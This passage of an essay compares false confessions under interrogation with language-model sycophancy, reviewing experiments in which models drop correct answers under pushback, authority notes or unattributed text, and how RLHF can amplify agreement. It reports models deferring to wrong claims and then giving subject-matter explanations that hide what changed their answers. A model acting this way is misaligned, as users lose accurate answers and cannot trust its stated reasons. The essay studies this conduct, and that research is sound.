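Joswin and colleagues also claim that the physician's hint erases the correct answer from inside the model. They trained a program to read the correct letter from the model's internal activity. Its accuracy was over 90% when there was no hint, but about 5% in the later stages of processing when a physician's hint had changed the answer. However, without the hint, the correct letter was also the letter the model was about to give, so the program may have been reading the model's choice rather than its knowledge. In one of their examples, the model reasons correctly about a diabetic patient's urine with or without the hint, and then picks an option that contradicts its reasoning, so it clearly still had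 the medical knowledge.

Heaton lied about what an insider had found, and the nearest controlled test is Kumar and Chopra's *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026). They asked eight models trivia questions and added a note reading "According to the verified source, the answer is [X]", where X was wrong. In seven of the eight, including GPT-5.4, the note overturned between 45% and 88% of the answers that the model had otherwise got right. Gemini 3.1 Pro showed no increase in wrong answers. In all five models tested with different wordings, vaguer notes worked less well than the one citing a "verified" source.

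Most models changed their answers more often when shown the source than when a user claimed to be a domain expert who was pretty sure of the same wrong answer. This fits the finding by Yang and colleagues that bad arguments, including claims of expertise, worked no better than plain repetition. *SWAY* (2026) cites a study by Fanous and colleagues in which rebuttals with citations were the most effective kind.

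Kumar and Chopra then looked for separate causes inside the models and identified one pattern of internal activity that goes with a source's endorsement and another that goes with a user's. In three models, removing the source pattern reduced agreement with wrong sources by 64 to 78 percentage points, while removing the user pattern reduced it by at most 11. But the effects overlapped in one of the three, where removing the source pattern reduced agreement with users as much as removing the user pattern did. Even so, a model trained not to defer to users may still give way when a user invokes somebody else, as Heaton did.

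False evidence therefore has a similar effect on models and suspects. In Kassin and Kiechel's experiment, a false witness made students more likely to sign a confession and to believe it. But models give way to less detailed evidence. The trivia note names no source and gives no reason, and a suspect told only that "a verified source" had placed him at the scene would probably ask who the source was.

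### A wrong answer with nobody behind it

A user who pushes back puts social pressure on the model and adds a wrong answer to its context. Hu and Qu (2026) separated the two in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* by removing the speaker.

The researchers tested six models on seven sets of multiple-choice questions. Each model answered a question, received a short inserted text, and answered again. In the main version, the text repeated one wrong answer six times. The researchers used the wrong option that the model had originally rated most likely, and varied only who seemed to be giving the answer.

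| Inserted text | Correct answers that became wrong |
|---|---|
| A request to double-check | 10.3% |
| Six neutral reminders, such as to review the question | 19.7% |
| Six lines naming an option that didn't exist | 15.2% |
| Six numbered people, each giving the wrong answer | 57.4% |
| "The answer is B" six times, with no speaker | 66.5% |
| Six named people, speaking conversationally | 66.8% |
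| A panel of six expert professors | 79.4% |
| The wrong answer in a retrieved reference | 80.4% |

The panel of professors changed answers 69 percentage points more often than a request to double-check did. The text alone, with no apparent speaker, accounts for 56 of those points, about four-fifths. Attributing the lines to numbered people made them less effective. Paraphrased lines had about the same effect (65.9%) as lines repeated word for word.

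In a smaller test with two of the models and two sets of questions, Hu and Qu varied the number of lines:

| Correct answers that became wrong | One line | Two lines | Three lines | Six lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same line each time, no speaker | 91.6% | 83.0% | 81.4% | 74.7% |
| A different named speaker for each line | 51.3% | 67.2% | 68.6% | 62.7% |

One anonymous line overturned 91.6% of correct answers, compared with 51.3% for one named speaker, but repeating the anonymous line made it less effective. Hu and Qu suggest that a single line looks like a useful cue, while six identical ones begin to look like tampering. Their results show that the presence of a wrong answer matters and give no sign that repeating it adds pressure, even though they often describe the effect as one of repeated text. All the lines arrived in one block, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a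 user repeats the same claim over many rounds.

After changing from a right answer to a wrong one, the models gave the wrong answer an average probability of 0.92, up from 0.06 at the start. These are probabilities for the model's next letter, so the model would almost always choose the wrong option if asked again in that context. They don't show whether the model "believes" the answer, because a model that was merely going along with the text would also be very likely to write that letter.

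When the researchers asked models to justify answers they had changed without any speaker involved, 95% of the explanations gave reasons from the subject matter. Only 1.4% acknowledged that the model had reconsidered, and 2.9% referred to other people or a consensus, though the text had mentioned neither. A reader who saw only these explanations would conclude that the model had thought of a better argument.

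Hu and Qu suspect that models treat the inserted answer as evidence, which would make its effect informational influence. That fits the strong effect of a retrieved reference. In another small test, labelling the lines as an unrelated random string reduced the share of overturned answers from 97.0% to 52.0%, so the models did take some account of where the text came from. But 52% is still very high for text labelled as irrelevant, and a request to double-check overturned only 7.5% on the same two models and sets of questions. Some of the effect may be a cruder tendency to reproduce whatever answer is nearby. Consistent with this, *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (2026) reports that moving an authority's wrong claim from the start of a prompt to the end, without changing a word, made models defer to it more often, by up to 9.9 points.

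The six models are small and now old, so their rates shouldn't be applied to current systems. Prompt layout also mattered a great deal. The same two models lost 97.0% of their correct answers after six bare lines in one test and 74.7% in another. A model might also attribute unexplained text to the user who sent it, so in a sense every prompt has a speaker.

Even so, the comparison shows that most tests of pushback don't separate social pressure from the effect of simply seeing another answer. If a user says "No, it's one in three" and the model agrees, the usual explanation is that the model gave in to the user. But part of the effect might remain if "one in three" had appeared in unattributed text. The same applies to the consistent answers that models abandoned in the experiment by Guo and colleagues. In Hu and Qu's experiment, unattributed text overturned more than half of the answers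 to which models had first given a probability above 0.99. A model can thus abandon an answer it was sure of without any social pressure, so its earlier certainty doesn't prove that sycophancy caused the change.

### Repetition makes statements seem truer to people

People, too, can come to believe a statement more through repetition alone. In *Frequency and the Conference of Referential Validity* (1977), Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino asked students in three sessions, two weeks apart, to rate how sure they were that 60 plausible statements were true. Some statements appeared in every session. The students' ratings rose for these repeated statements, true and false alike, but not for the others.

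Psychologists call this the *illusory truth effect*. The usual explanation is that a familiar statement is easier to take in, and people take that ease as a sign of truth. Ease is often a fair guide, because true statements tend to come up more often than any particular falsehood. However, in *Knowledge Does Not Protect Against Illusory Truth* (2015), Fazio and colleagues found the effect even for statements that contradicted what participants knew.

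Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, showed people trivia statements up to 27 times. People rated a statement as truer the more often they had seen it, but the second encounter raised the rating most and each later one added less.

Hu and Qu mention the illusory truth effect as a parallel to what repetition does in models. Neither effect requires a speaker or a threat, but otherwise the match is poor:

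- **More repetition strengthens the effect in people.** In Hu and Qu's test, the first bare line had the most effect on models and further copies weakened it.
- **The effect in people lasts.** Students carried the familiarity with them for weeks, whereas inserted text affects a model only while it is in the context.
- **People's ratings shift only modestly.** A student who becomes a little more inclined to believe a trivia statement hasn't done what a model does when it drops a correct answer and gives the wrong one a probability of 0.92.

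Each repetition could make an accusation more familiar to a suspect and therefore seem truer, even without exhaustion or fear. Experimenters produced more false memories of a burglary film when they repeated misleading questions about it, which suggests that something like this can happen with events as well as trivia. But a suspect has much better grounds for rejecting an accusation of murder than a student has for rejecting an unfamiliar claim about sport. If familiarity does contribute to false confessions, the trivia experiments suggest that the first few repetitions have more effect than those in the tenth hour.

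## What takes the place of fatigue, escape and memory in a model?

After ten hours of questioning, a suspect is tired, wants to leave and remembers what he has already said. A language model doesn't tire and gains nothing when a conversation ends. It has a complete record of its earlier replies, but that record works very differently from a suspect's memory. Models still give way, so either something else has the same effect as these human causes, or giving way doesn't require them.

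### Long conversations do make models worse

According to theories of self-regulatory decline, resisting pressure uses something up. Nothing in a model is used up during a conversation, because the only change is that the context gets longer, while the weights stay the same. A fresh copy of the model given the same transcript would therefore be as likely as the original to produce any particular reply.

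Models can still do worse in longer conversations. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split the instructions for 600 tasks, such as writing code or solving maths problems, into pieces. A simulated user revealed at most one piece per message. One problem asks how long Jay will need to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, and gives the numbers later.

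Across 15 models, scores were 39% lower on average when the instruction was split across several messages than when the model got it all at once. Models given all the pieces in a single message scored about 95% as well as with the original instruction, so the splitting itself lost little information. They did badly in the longer conversations even though they could make several attempts, and the conversation ended as soon as one was right.

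This looks like fatigue, but several of the results don't fit that explanation:

- **Two messages were enough to cause the drop.** When Laban and colleagues split 31 tasks into anything from two to eight pieces, two models already did much worse with two, and further splitting made little difference. Fatigue should build up.
- **Some long conversations caused no drop.** Two models translated a ten-sentence document two sentences at a time about as well as they translated it all at once. Each sentence could mostly be translated separately, so later messages didn't change what the model had to do with earlier ones.
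- **Repeating the instruction helped.** GPT-4o scored 93.0 with the full instruction and 59.1 when it arrived in pieces. Restating everything at the end of the same conversation raised the score to 76.6, although that made the conversation even longer.

The models' best runs were only 16% worse in the split conversations, but the gap between their best and worst runs more than doubled. They could often still do the task, though much less reliably. Laban and colleagues found that models tended to guess the missing details, answer too early and then build on their own mistakes. Restating the instruction recovered only about half of the loss, possibly because those mistakes stayed in the context.

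Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, also blame the interaction rather than a loss of ability. They added a program that rewrote the user's vague messages as explicit instructions, which significantly reduced the drop in performance in several models.

Length alone can also be a problem. Laban and colleagues cite earlier research in which models did worse when the context ran to tens of thousands of tokens, the word fragments that models process. This is more like searching for a sentence in a thicker file than like being tired, and deleting the irrelevant text solves it immediately.

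None of these simulated users disagreed with the model, so the experiments can't show that long conversations make models easier to pressure. He and colleagues checked for "model fatigue" and found that repeating questions without pushback hardly affected accuracy. Length might still matter indirectly, because Laban and colleagues found that models gave too much weight to the first and last messages compared with those in between. In a long argument, that would favour the user's latest objection over the model's earlier explanations.

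### Training can reward agreement in advance

A suspect can make a short-sighted decision to confess because confessing promises a way out of the room, and every extra hour of questioning can make that more attractive. A hundred objections put no more strain on a model than one does, and conceding gives it no escape. If it has an incentive to agree, training has already built that into its weights.

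The usual explanation starts with the people who choose between pairs of replies to produce training data. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, analysed a set of such choices published by the AI company Anthropic. They described the replies using 23 features, such as whether a reply matched the user's beliefs, and fitted a statistical model to predict which reply people preferred. It correctly predicted 71.3% of the choices not used to fit it. All else being equal, people preferred replies that matched the user's beliefs.

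Developers typically use these choices to train a *reward model*, a program that scores replies, and then adjust the language model to produce replies with higher scores. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out mathematically when this makes agreement more common. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the name for this kind of training.)

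In a common version, the difference between two scores corresponds to how often people prefer one reply to the other:

P(people prefer reply 1) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(*r*₁ − *r*₂))

Suppose people choose a reply that agrees with a user's false claim over one that corrects it 60% of the time. The agreeing reply then scores higher by ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4), or about 0.41. In the idealised case that Shapira and colleagues analyse, training changes the probability of each reply *y* as follows:

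new probability of *y* ∝ old probability of *y* × e^(*βr*(*y*))

Here *β* is how hard the training pushes towards high scores, and ∝ means that the probabilities are then rescaled to add up to 1. If all agreeing replies have the same score and all correcting replies have the same lower score, training multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5^*β*. The table applies this to two invented models:

| Chance of agreeing with the false claim | Before training | *β* = 1 | *β* = 5 | *β* = 10 |
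|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model that often agreed already | 20% | 27% | 65% | 94% |
| Model that almost never agreed | 0.1% | 0.15% | 0.8% | 5.5% |

A mild preference among the people rating replies can become a strong tendency in the model. The effect is much smaller if the model almost always corrected the claim before training on those ratings. This fits Yang and colleagues' finding that models rarely give way on plain facts but often do on hard puzzles, although it doesn't prove that training caused the difference.

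Real scores are less tidy than in this example. Shapira and colleagues show that strong training can make agreement more common even if agreeing replies score lower on average, because a few of them score extremely high. In their experiments, reward models often scored agreement higher, and this predicted the direction of change in the language models' behaviour.

Later research suggests that human preferences do not consistently teach models to flatter people. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) re-examined three sets of preference data, taking into account whether the user's claim was valid. The preferred replies were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences in favour of agreement often came where agreeing was appropriate.

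A model can also become sycophantic without any visible preference for agreement in its training data. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), a model learned from pairs of replies written by two other models. The preferred replies agreed with the user 5.93% of the time, compared with 6.41% for the rejected ones. When only one reply in a pair endorsed a false premise, it was the preferred reply 10.6% of the time. Sycophantic agreement still passed to the new model, apparently through faint patterns spread across many pairs. Developers therefore can't rule out sycophancy just by checking their data for flattery.

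A model's trained tendency to agree resembles compliance, the trait that Gudjonsson's questionnaire measures, more than it resembles a suspect's wish to escape. A compliant suspect has this trait before the interview begins, while the wish to escape may grow during it. The model's tendency is also present before the conversation begins, which would help explain why many models give way at the first push or not at all.

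A model's risk of giving way could change as objections accumulate. Training shapes how a model responds to whole conversations, and the theory treats everything said so far as part of the prompt. A model could have learned to agree more readily after a fifth objection than after a first, without anything in it wearing down.

### How a model's earlier answers affect it

A model's weights and context both partly serve as memory, but a conversation changes only the context. People have no such separation, so what a suspect hears during interrogation can alter his memory of the night of the crime, and he may later be unable to distinguish what he remembers from what he was told.

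A model is more like a man who forgets everything after each reply and reads the full transcript before the next. He can see exactly what he said, but he can only infer why from the transcript.

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, tested how much it matters whether a model can see its own answer. They asked a small model, Gemma 3 12B, which of two latitudes was correct for a given city. They then gave Gemma advice, supposedly from another model, and told it how often that model was right. The advice supported Gemma's answer, opposed it or was blank, and Gemma then answered again.

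The researchers left Gemma's first answer in the context in half of the conditions and replaced it with "xx" in the others. They couldn't do this with people, because a person can't be made to forget an answer they have just given.

Gemma changed its answer 13.1% of the time when it could see its first answer and 32.5% when it couldn't. After opposing advice, the figures were 39.2% and 85.0%. Seeing the answer also raised Gemma's confidence in it by about 21 percentage points, although the answer contained no new information. Kumaran and colleagues measured confidence from the probabilities the model assigned to the two options, not by asking it how sure it was.

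In an easier task with even and odd numbers, the researchers sometimes replaced Gemma's correct answer with a wrong one. Gemma changed these wrong answers 74.5% of the time and its own correct answers 8.8% of the time, so it wasn't merely copying the earlier answer. When the researchers attributed the first answer to another model, seeing it no longer made Gemma less likely to change its answer.

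This resembles the effect that signing an answer had on Deutsch and Gerard's students. It doesn't conflict with Yang and colleagues' finding that starting with a correct answer gave models little protection on hard puzzles. Their models could see their earlier answers whether right or wrong, so the study didn't measure the effect of seeing them.

Gemma also gave opposing advice too much weight. Suppose a model is 80% sure of its answer and an adviser who is right 70% of the time picks the other option. By Bayes' rule, the model's confidence should fall to 63%. When Gemma's first answer was hidden, opposing advice on average moved its confidence 2.58 times as far as it should have. In this example, a shift that large would lower the model's confidence to about 37%, and it would switch answers. Supporting advice moved Gemma's confidence by only about 10% more than it should have.

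Even useless advice had a strong effect. An adviser who is right half the time on two-option questions provides no information. Yet when Gemma's initial answer was hidden from it, the model switched more often than not after such advice, unless its initial confidence had been above about 77%.

In ordinary pushback the model can see its earlier answer, so both biases affect it. In this experiment they partly cancelled out. After opposing advice, Gemma was about 30 percentage points less confident than it should have been when its answer was hidden, but about 9 points too confident when the answer was visible.

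Kumaran and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences may make models too sensitive to disagreement, but they didn't test this. The larger models they tested, including GPT-4o, showed the same tendency to stick to a visible answer, though all are now old. The experiment stopped after one piece of advice. Once a model has conceded, the false answer is in the context as its own, so the same bias could then make the model stick to the mistake.

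### The same pressure, spread out or all at once

If earlier messages affect later replies, the same pressure might have more effect when applied in stages. Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026), in *Knowledge After Collapse*, tested this on three small models. They used only questions that a model had answered correctly when asked in two different wordings.

The user tried four times to get the model to accept a particular wrong answer, first by contradicting it, then by asserting the answer confidently, insisting further and claiming that a trusted reference agreed. In one version, each of the four user messages contained one attempt. In the others, all four attempts came in the last message or the first, and the remaining messages were meaningless filler. All versions had the same number of messages and the same length.

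| Model | One attempt per message | All in the last message | All in the first message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 51 of 110 (46%) | 21 of 110 (19%) | 12 of 110 (11%) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 69 of 105 (66%) | 59 of 105 (56%) | 59 of 105 (56%) |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 57 of 80 (71%) | 58 of 80 (73%) | 15 of 80 (19%) |

The table shows how often each model adopted the false answer. For Qwen, spreading out the pressure more than doubled the rate compared with putting it all in the last message. Of the three differences between those two versions, only this one remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

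The comparison with the first message is less informative because both the spacing and the timing of the pressure differ. DeepSeek adopted far fewer false answers when the pressure came early and filler followed, but spacing made no difference when the last message contained some pressure. In a less careful experiment, researchers could have mistaken the first result for evidence that the model was being worn down.

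Qwen's result is better evidence of a gradual effect, because the user said the same things in both versions. But the model didn't write the replies between the user's messages. The scripted reply to the first false claim, for example, was "I have noted that statement." The transcript of the spread-out version shows the assistant repeatedly letting the claim pass. That might make agreement the natural next step, much as a suspect who has stopped objecting finds it harder to start again. The experiment doesn't test this explanation.

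### What happens after a concession

Dutta and colleagues also examined what happens after a model gives way. They applied the same four kinds of pressure, one per message, let the model write its own replies, and stopped at the first reply that adopted the false answer. They then continued the conversation from that point in several separate ways. This is like questioning a suspect repeatedly from the moment of his confession, without him remembering the other attempts.

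In the most careful comparison, the versions differed only in their earlier text. Each ended with the original question and an instruction to answer from the model's own knowledge, "disregarding any prior claims".

| Text before the final question | Llama 3.2 3B, correct | Qwen 3.5 4B, correct | DeepSeek-R1 8B, correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full conversation, including the pressure and the false answer | 16 of 46 | 27 of 31 | 30 of 34 |
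| The original question and the model's correct answer | 32 of 46 | 31 of 31 | 34 of 34 |
| The original question and a neutral reply | 42 of 46 | 30 of 31 | 33 of 34 |
| Nothing | 41 of 46 | 29 of 31 | 32 of 34 |

Llama answered correctly in 35% of cases with the full history and 91% with the neutral one. The other two models were nearly always correct with either, and Dutta and colleagues warn that only Llama's difference remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Llama's 35% figure isn't very stable, since it got only 7 of the 46 cases (15%) right with the full history in an earlier run under different technical conditions.

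Llama did worse when the context contained its own correct answer than when it contained a neutral reply, although this difference could be due to chance. In the first case, the correct answer was the only earlier claim, so the instruction to disregard earlier claims may have suggested that it was wrong.

The model's commitment to its own concession seems to matter less than the user's claims. In a related test with Llama and Qwen, the researchers kept the rest of the conversation but replaced the model's false answer with a quotation marked as unverified. They could rule out an average effect of more than 10 percentage points. When they also presented the user's claims as unverified quotations, false answers fell from 70 of 167 to 13. The added warning that the claims were unverified probably accounts for part of that drop.

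Lengthening the conversation didn't make the answers worse. In a version with milder disagreement, Llama gave 24 correct answers out of 47 when asked immediately after conceding, and 33 when five irrelevant exchanges came between the concession and the question. If the model were running out of some resource, its answers should not improve as the conversation gets longer.

These are small models, and all the figures depend on how the user phrased the pressure. In three models, twelve other wordings produced on average between 13 and 29 percentage points fewer concessions than the standard one. Six larger models gave way on only 4% to 22% of the questions they had answered correctly. When asked again after giving way, they answered correctly in 79 of 87 cases in the same conversation and 75 of 87 in a new one, so starting again had no general benefit for them.

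### Did the model believe it?

The eight small models in the main experiment usually returned to the correct answer in a new conversation. Llama 3.2 3B did so in 267 of 300 cases. The earlier conversation had not altered the model's weights, so no change carried over to the new one. By contrast, two of the Beatrice Six still had vivid "memories" of a killing after DNA evidence had cleared them.

A suspect who confesses during interrogation and retracts afterwards has usually made a compliant confession. A model that gives in to pushback but returns to the right answer in a new conversation looks similar. But the suspect remembers the interrogation when he retracts, while the new conversation contains no trace of the pressure. A man who had come to believe he was guilty would also say he was innocent if his memory of the interrogation were erased. A correct answer in a new conversation therefore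 rules out an altered memory, but it can't show whether the model was "persuaded" in the old one.

A model's behavior in the same conversation after the user stops pushing is more informative. In their main experiment, Dutta and colleagues told models to set aside the user's claims and answer the question again. Qwen 3.5 4B returned to the correct answer in 185 of 199 cases, so its concessions look like compliance. Llama 3.2 3B did so in only 24 of 300, which suggests that the false answers had a more lasting effect on it. However, in the later comparison with 46 cases, only 17 of Llama's 30 failures to return to the correct answer repeated the false one, and in the other 13 it gave no answer or a different one.

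Even when Qwen went back to a correct answer, it did not always keep it. It correctly named Tyra Banks as the creator of *The Tyra Banks Show*, switched to a false answer under pressure and then returned to the correct one. When asked a reworded version of the question after five unrelated exchanges, it gave the false answer again.

The models mostly followed whatever the user asserted last, rather than holding on to the false answers as people hold on to convictions. In another test, three small models accepted the right answer in 108 of 115 cases when a user stated it without evidence. When the user instead repeated a false claim and added verified evidence against it, the models gave the right answer in only 24 of 115.

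Researchers distinguish what people say from what they believe and remember. With a model, it isn't clear what to measure as belief. Asking how sure it is doesn't help much. In a smaller set of conversations, Qwen and Llama reported at least 80% confidence in 123 of the 124 false answers they gave under pressure. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, argues that a model's stated confidence mainly reflects how ready it is to commit to an answer. The probabilities it assigns to possible answers track the evidence and its accuracy more closely.

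Those probabilities also depend on the context. Before the pressure, Llama on average gave the correct answer a higher probability than the false one. When it conceded, it favoured the false answer, and when asked again in the same conversation, it favoured the correct one again, but by a smaller margin than at first. This could mean that its belief changed twice, but a model that was only going along with the user would also assign a high probability to the words the user wanted.

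Saying that a model gave a certain answer in a certain context is safer than saying it believed that answer. Dutta and colleagues also tried to restore correct answers by altering the model's internal activity, but this failed in all 13 cases they tested. They say their experiments don't examine how models store knowledge.

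## Do the safeguards against false confession work on models?

Each safeguard against false confessions is based on an assumption about why people confess, so trying the safeguards on models can test whether models give way for the same reasons. Rest should help a suspect who gives in from exhaustion, but not a model, which doesn't tire. Better evidence should help both suspects and models if false evidence misleads them.

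| Safeguard for suspects | What it changes | Nearest measure for a model |
|---|---|---|
| Rest and limits on questioning | Fatigue, and the number of chances to give in | A pause, a limit on messages, or a new conversation |
| Ban on false evidence | The claims the suspect has to reason from | Checking claims before the model relies on them |
| Lawyer or other independent adult | Isolation and lack of advice | An independent checker |
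| Full recording | How police behave and what courts can see | Keeping the whole conversation |
| Information-gathering interview | The presumption of guilt | Asking without stating a preferred answer |

### Rest, time limits and starting again

In England and Wales, the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 (PACE) governs how police detain and question suspects. Under the detailed rules in *PACE Code C 2023* (2023), a detainee must have at least eight hours of continuous rest in any 24, normally at night. Interviewers should allow a short break about every two hours. Police have a good deal of discretion over the rest period, because they may delay or interrupt it for several reasons, including when not doing so would "prejudice the outcome of the investigation".

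The best evidence for requiring rest is the experiment by Frenda and colleagues, in which sleep-deprived students were much more likely than rested ones to sign a false statement. The effect of PACE's rest rule would be hard to measure, because PACE also made police record interviews and introduced other protections. Hardcastle, Paul and Cape (2026) say in *Keeping pace?* that later legislation and the changing role of custody officers have weakened suspects' position.

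If a user waits eight hours between messages, the model still processes the same text with the same weights, so the wait can't help it resist. Limiting the number of messages might help, because it leaves the model fewer chances to give way. A limit would do little against a user who repeats one wrong answer, since most concessions to that kind of pressure come at the first push. But in the 25-turn test by Tang and colleagues, a five-turn limit would have prevented every case in which GPT-5.6 Terra accepted a stereotype.

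That benefit wouldn't show that the model was wearing down, just as a benefit from time limits on police questioning wouldn't show that suspects were. Kassin and colleagues recommend limits that officers can exceed only with a supervisor's permission, which makes sense whether or not long questioning erodes resistance. Rest is a better test of the fatigue explanation because it doesn't reduce the number of accusations a suspect hears.

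A new conversation removes much more than rest does. It leaves the model with no trace of the user's claims, whereas Peter Reilly would still have remembered failing the polygraph after eight hours of sleep. In *Reset Is Not Recovery*, Shnaidman (2026) compared new conversations with gentler remedies, using seven older open models and two sets of 500 multiple-choice questions. A user argued for a wrong answer with growing insistence and then stopped. Shnaidman counted a model as recovered on a set of questions only if its accuracy and the probabilities it gave the answers returned almost to what they were without pressure.

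| Remedy after the pressure | Recoveries, out of 14 |
|---|---|
| The user retracts the claim, a system message says to ignore it, or the model checks its own answer | 2–3 for each remedy |
| A neutral summary replaces the conversation | 11 |
| A factual restatement of the task replaces the conversation | 12 |
| The conversation is deleted | 14 |

The last result was almost inevitable, since deleting the conversation recreates the condition without pressure. The failures are more informative. On the harder set of questions, after a user told Mistral-7B to ignore the earlier pressure, it still gave the wrong answer a probability 66 percentage points higher than without pressure. Withdrawing a false claim appears to be much less effective than deleting it from the conversation.

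This may mostly be a problem for small models. The six larger models that Dutta and colleagues tested did about as well when asked again in the same conversation as in a new one. Starting a new conversation also deletes any true corrections the user has made.

### Better evidence and independent advice

England, Germany, Japan, Australia and all the Nordic countries are among the countries that ban police from presenting false evidence. In the United States, Illinois and Oregon banned police from lying to minors during interrogations in 2021, and at least eight other states have since passed similar laws. Kassin and colleagues want the ban to cover adults too. They base their case on proven false confessions and laboratory experiments, not on data showing that false confessions fell after a ban.

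They also point out that false evidence has the same effect on a suspect whether or not the detective believes it, so a ban on lying would not protect a suspect from a laboratory's honest mistake. Models face this problem all the time, because many users who push a wrong answer sincerely believe it. A more useful rule for models would be to check a claim before relying on it.

Shnaidman tested an ideal version of this safeguard by keeping the pressure in the conversation but also giving the model trusted evidence from the benchmark. Accuracy rose from 36.8% to 92.9%, and the model chose the user's wrong answer on 4.3% of questions, down from 41.2%. This supports the prediction that better evidence helps models as well as people.

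However, the evidence in this test was always right, and the models may have just followed the latest authoritative statement. The small models that Dutta and colleagues tested usually accepted the right answer when a user merely asserted it, but not when the user repeated a false claim alongside verified evidence against that claim. Good evidence may therefore be much less effective while the user is still arguing against it.

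Suspects can also get help from someone independent of the police. In the United Kingdom, anyone under 18 and any adult with a mental health condition must have an "appropriate adult" present to protect their rights and welfare. Some American states require a lawyer for young suspects. A sympathetic companion isn't enough. Kassin and colleagues report that parents often don't know how to protect their children during an interrogation.

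The equivalent safeguard for a model would be a checker that sees the question but not the user's argument. No published study seems to have tested such a checker against pushback. Shnaidman's results suggest that independence matters, because asking the model to verify its answer within the same conversation rarely worked. But a second copy of the same model would still struggle with the same hard puzzles, just as a parent who doesn't know the law can't explain it.

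### Recording what happened

About 30 American states require police to record interrogations for at least some crimes. Kassin and colleagues describe a field study in which 61 investigators questioned mock suspects about a staged crime. Those who knew a camera was recording them used minimization less. In another study, researchers told some of 122 real suspects about the camera. None of those suspects refused to continue, and they confessed as often as those who weren't told.

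Recording also shows where the details in a confession came from. James Trainum, a retired detective, once took a confession from a suspect who turned out to be innocent. When he watched the recording years later, he found that he had unwittingly shown her evidence that she then put into her confession.

A recording helps people judge a confession, but they can still misjudge it. Courts convicted Christopher Tapp even though police had recorded his interrogations.

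Conversations with models already leave a complete transcript, so a recording requirement would not make the model firmer. The transcript can still help whoever relies on the answer, because Hu and Qu found that a model's explanation of a changed answer rarely mentions the text that changed it. Someone who reads only the explanation usually can't tell what changed the answer, just as a judge who reads only a signed confession can't see the interrogation that led to it.

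### Asking without accusing

The British alternative to accusatorial interrogation is called PEACE, after its stages:

- **Planning and preparation.** The interviewer prepares for the interview.
- **Engage and explain.** The interviewer builds rapport and explains how the interview will work.
- **Account.** The suspect gives a full account, which the interviewer can then compare with the evidence.
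- **Closure.** The interviewer brings the interview to an end.
- **Evaluation.** The interviewer reviews the interview.

Catlin and colleagues found that information-gathering methods get more true confessions than direct questioning. They rate the certainty of this finding as moderate, and all of the evidence comes from laboratory studies.

A user can similarly ask a model an open question before offering an opinion. Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Don't Tell*, found that models were substantially more sycophantic in response to statements than to questions. Sycophancy also rose as the user sounded more certain and when the wording was in the first person. Turning statements into questions before the model answered reduced sycophancy more reliably than telling the model not to be sycophantic.

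Some users have noticed this themselves. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) quotes one who avoids asking ChatGPT whether bananas are an allergen when they have also told it that they feel unwell after eating one, because it then "completely leans toward that angle".

These results cover how a question is first asked, not what happens after a user objects to the answer. A neutral question can't supply knowledge the model lacks. In the banana example, the user also leaves out a symptom that could matter. It would be better to mention it without suggesting the diagnosis.

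Simply warning the model seems to help less. In *Room to Reconsider*, an instruction not to change answers without a reason had no measurable effect on Qwen3-4B. Similarly, most American suspects waive their rights despite the *Miranda* warning.

### A diagnosticity ratio for models

A model that never changes its answer can't be talked into a mistake, but it also can't be corrected when it is wrong. Interrogation has a similar trade-off, which researchers measure with diagnosticity, the rate of true confessions divided by the rate of false ones. The nearest equivalent for models is the recovery rate divided by the flip rate.

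Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) measured both rates in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*. They asked Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B trivia questions, then challenged each answer with simple doubt, a claim of expertise, an emotional appeal or a claim that others disagreed. None of the challenges suggested a different answer. The table compares their results with those for a larger model in *Room to Reconsider*, which used four-option questions.

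| Model | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost | Ratio | Pushback helps if initial accuracy is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, trivia | 12.5% | 41.8% | 0.30 | 23% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, trivia | 14.0% | 43.1% | 0.32 | 24% |
| Qwen3-4B, four options, replies of up to 96 tokens | 12.3% | 8.4% | 1.5 | 59% |
| Qwen3-4B, four options, replies of up to 1,024 tokens | 43.2% | 13.6% | 3.2 | 76% |

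For a ratio *r*, the break-even accuracy in the last column is *r* ÷ (1 + *r*). The two small models got 46.6% and 56.0% of the trivia questions right before any selection, so challenging every answer would have made them less accurate.

In the cheating experiment by Russano and colleagues, even the worst interrogation had a diagnosticity of 2.0. But ratios for models and confessions aren't on the same scale, because a guilty student only has to admit cheating, while a model that is wrong also has to find the right answer. A model that replaces one wrong answer with another has correctly abandoned a mistake, but this counts as a failure in the recovery rate.

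Suppose a model abandons right and wrong answers equally often and picks a replacement at random. With four options, every change from a right answer is a flip, but only a third of changes from wrong answers are recoveries, so the ratio is 0.33. On trivia questions without listed options, it would be near zero. For confessions, by contrast, a method that can't tell guilty people from innocent ones has a ratio of 1. The small models' ratios of 0.30 and 0.32 are therefore bad for accuracy, but they are about what chance would produce.

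Unlike a guilty student, who knows that he cheated, a model that gets a trivia question wrong may never have learned the answer. The recovery rates are also imprecise because they come from only 34 questions per model.

Qwen3-4B did much better when it had room for a full reply. Its recovery rate more than tripled, while its flip rate rose only from 8.4% to 13.6%. This fits the finding that maximum reasoning prevented concessions on hard puzzles, since in both cases the models had more room to work out the answer.

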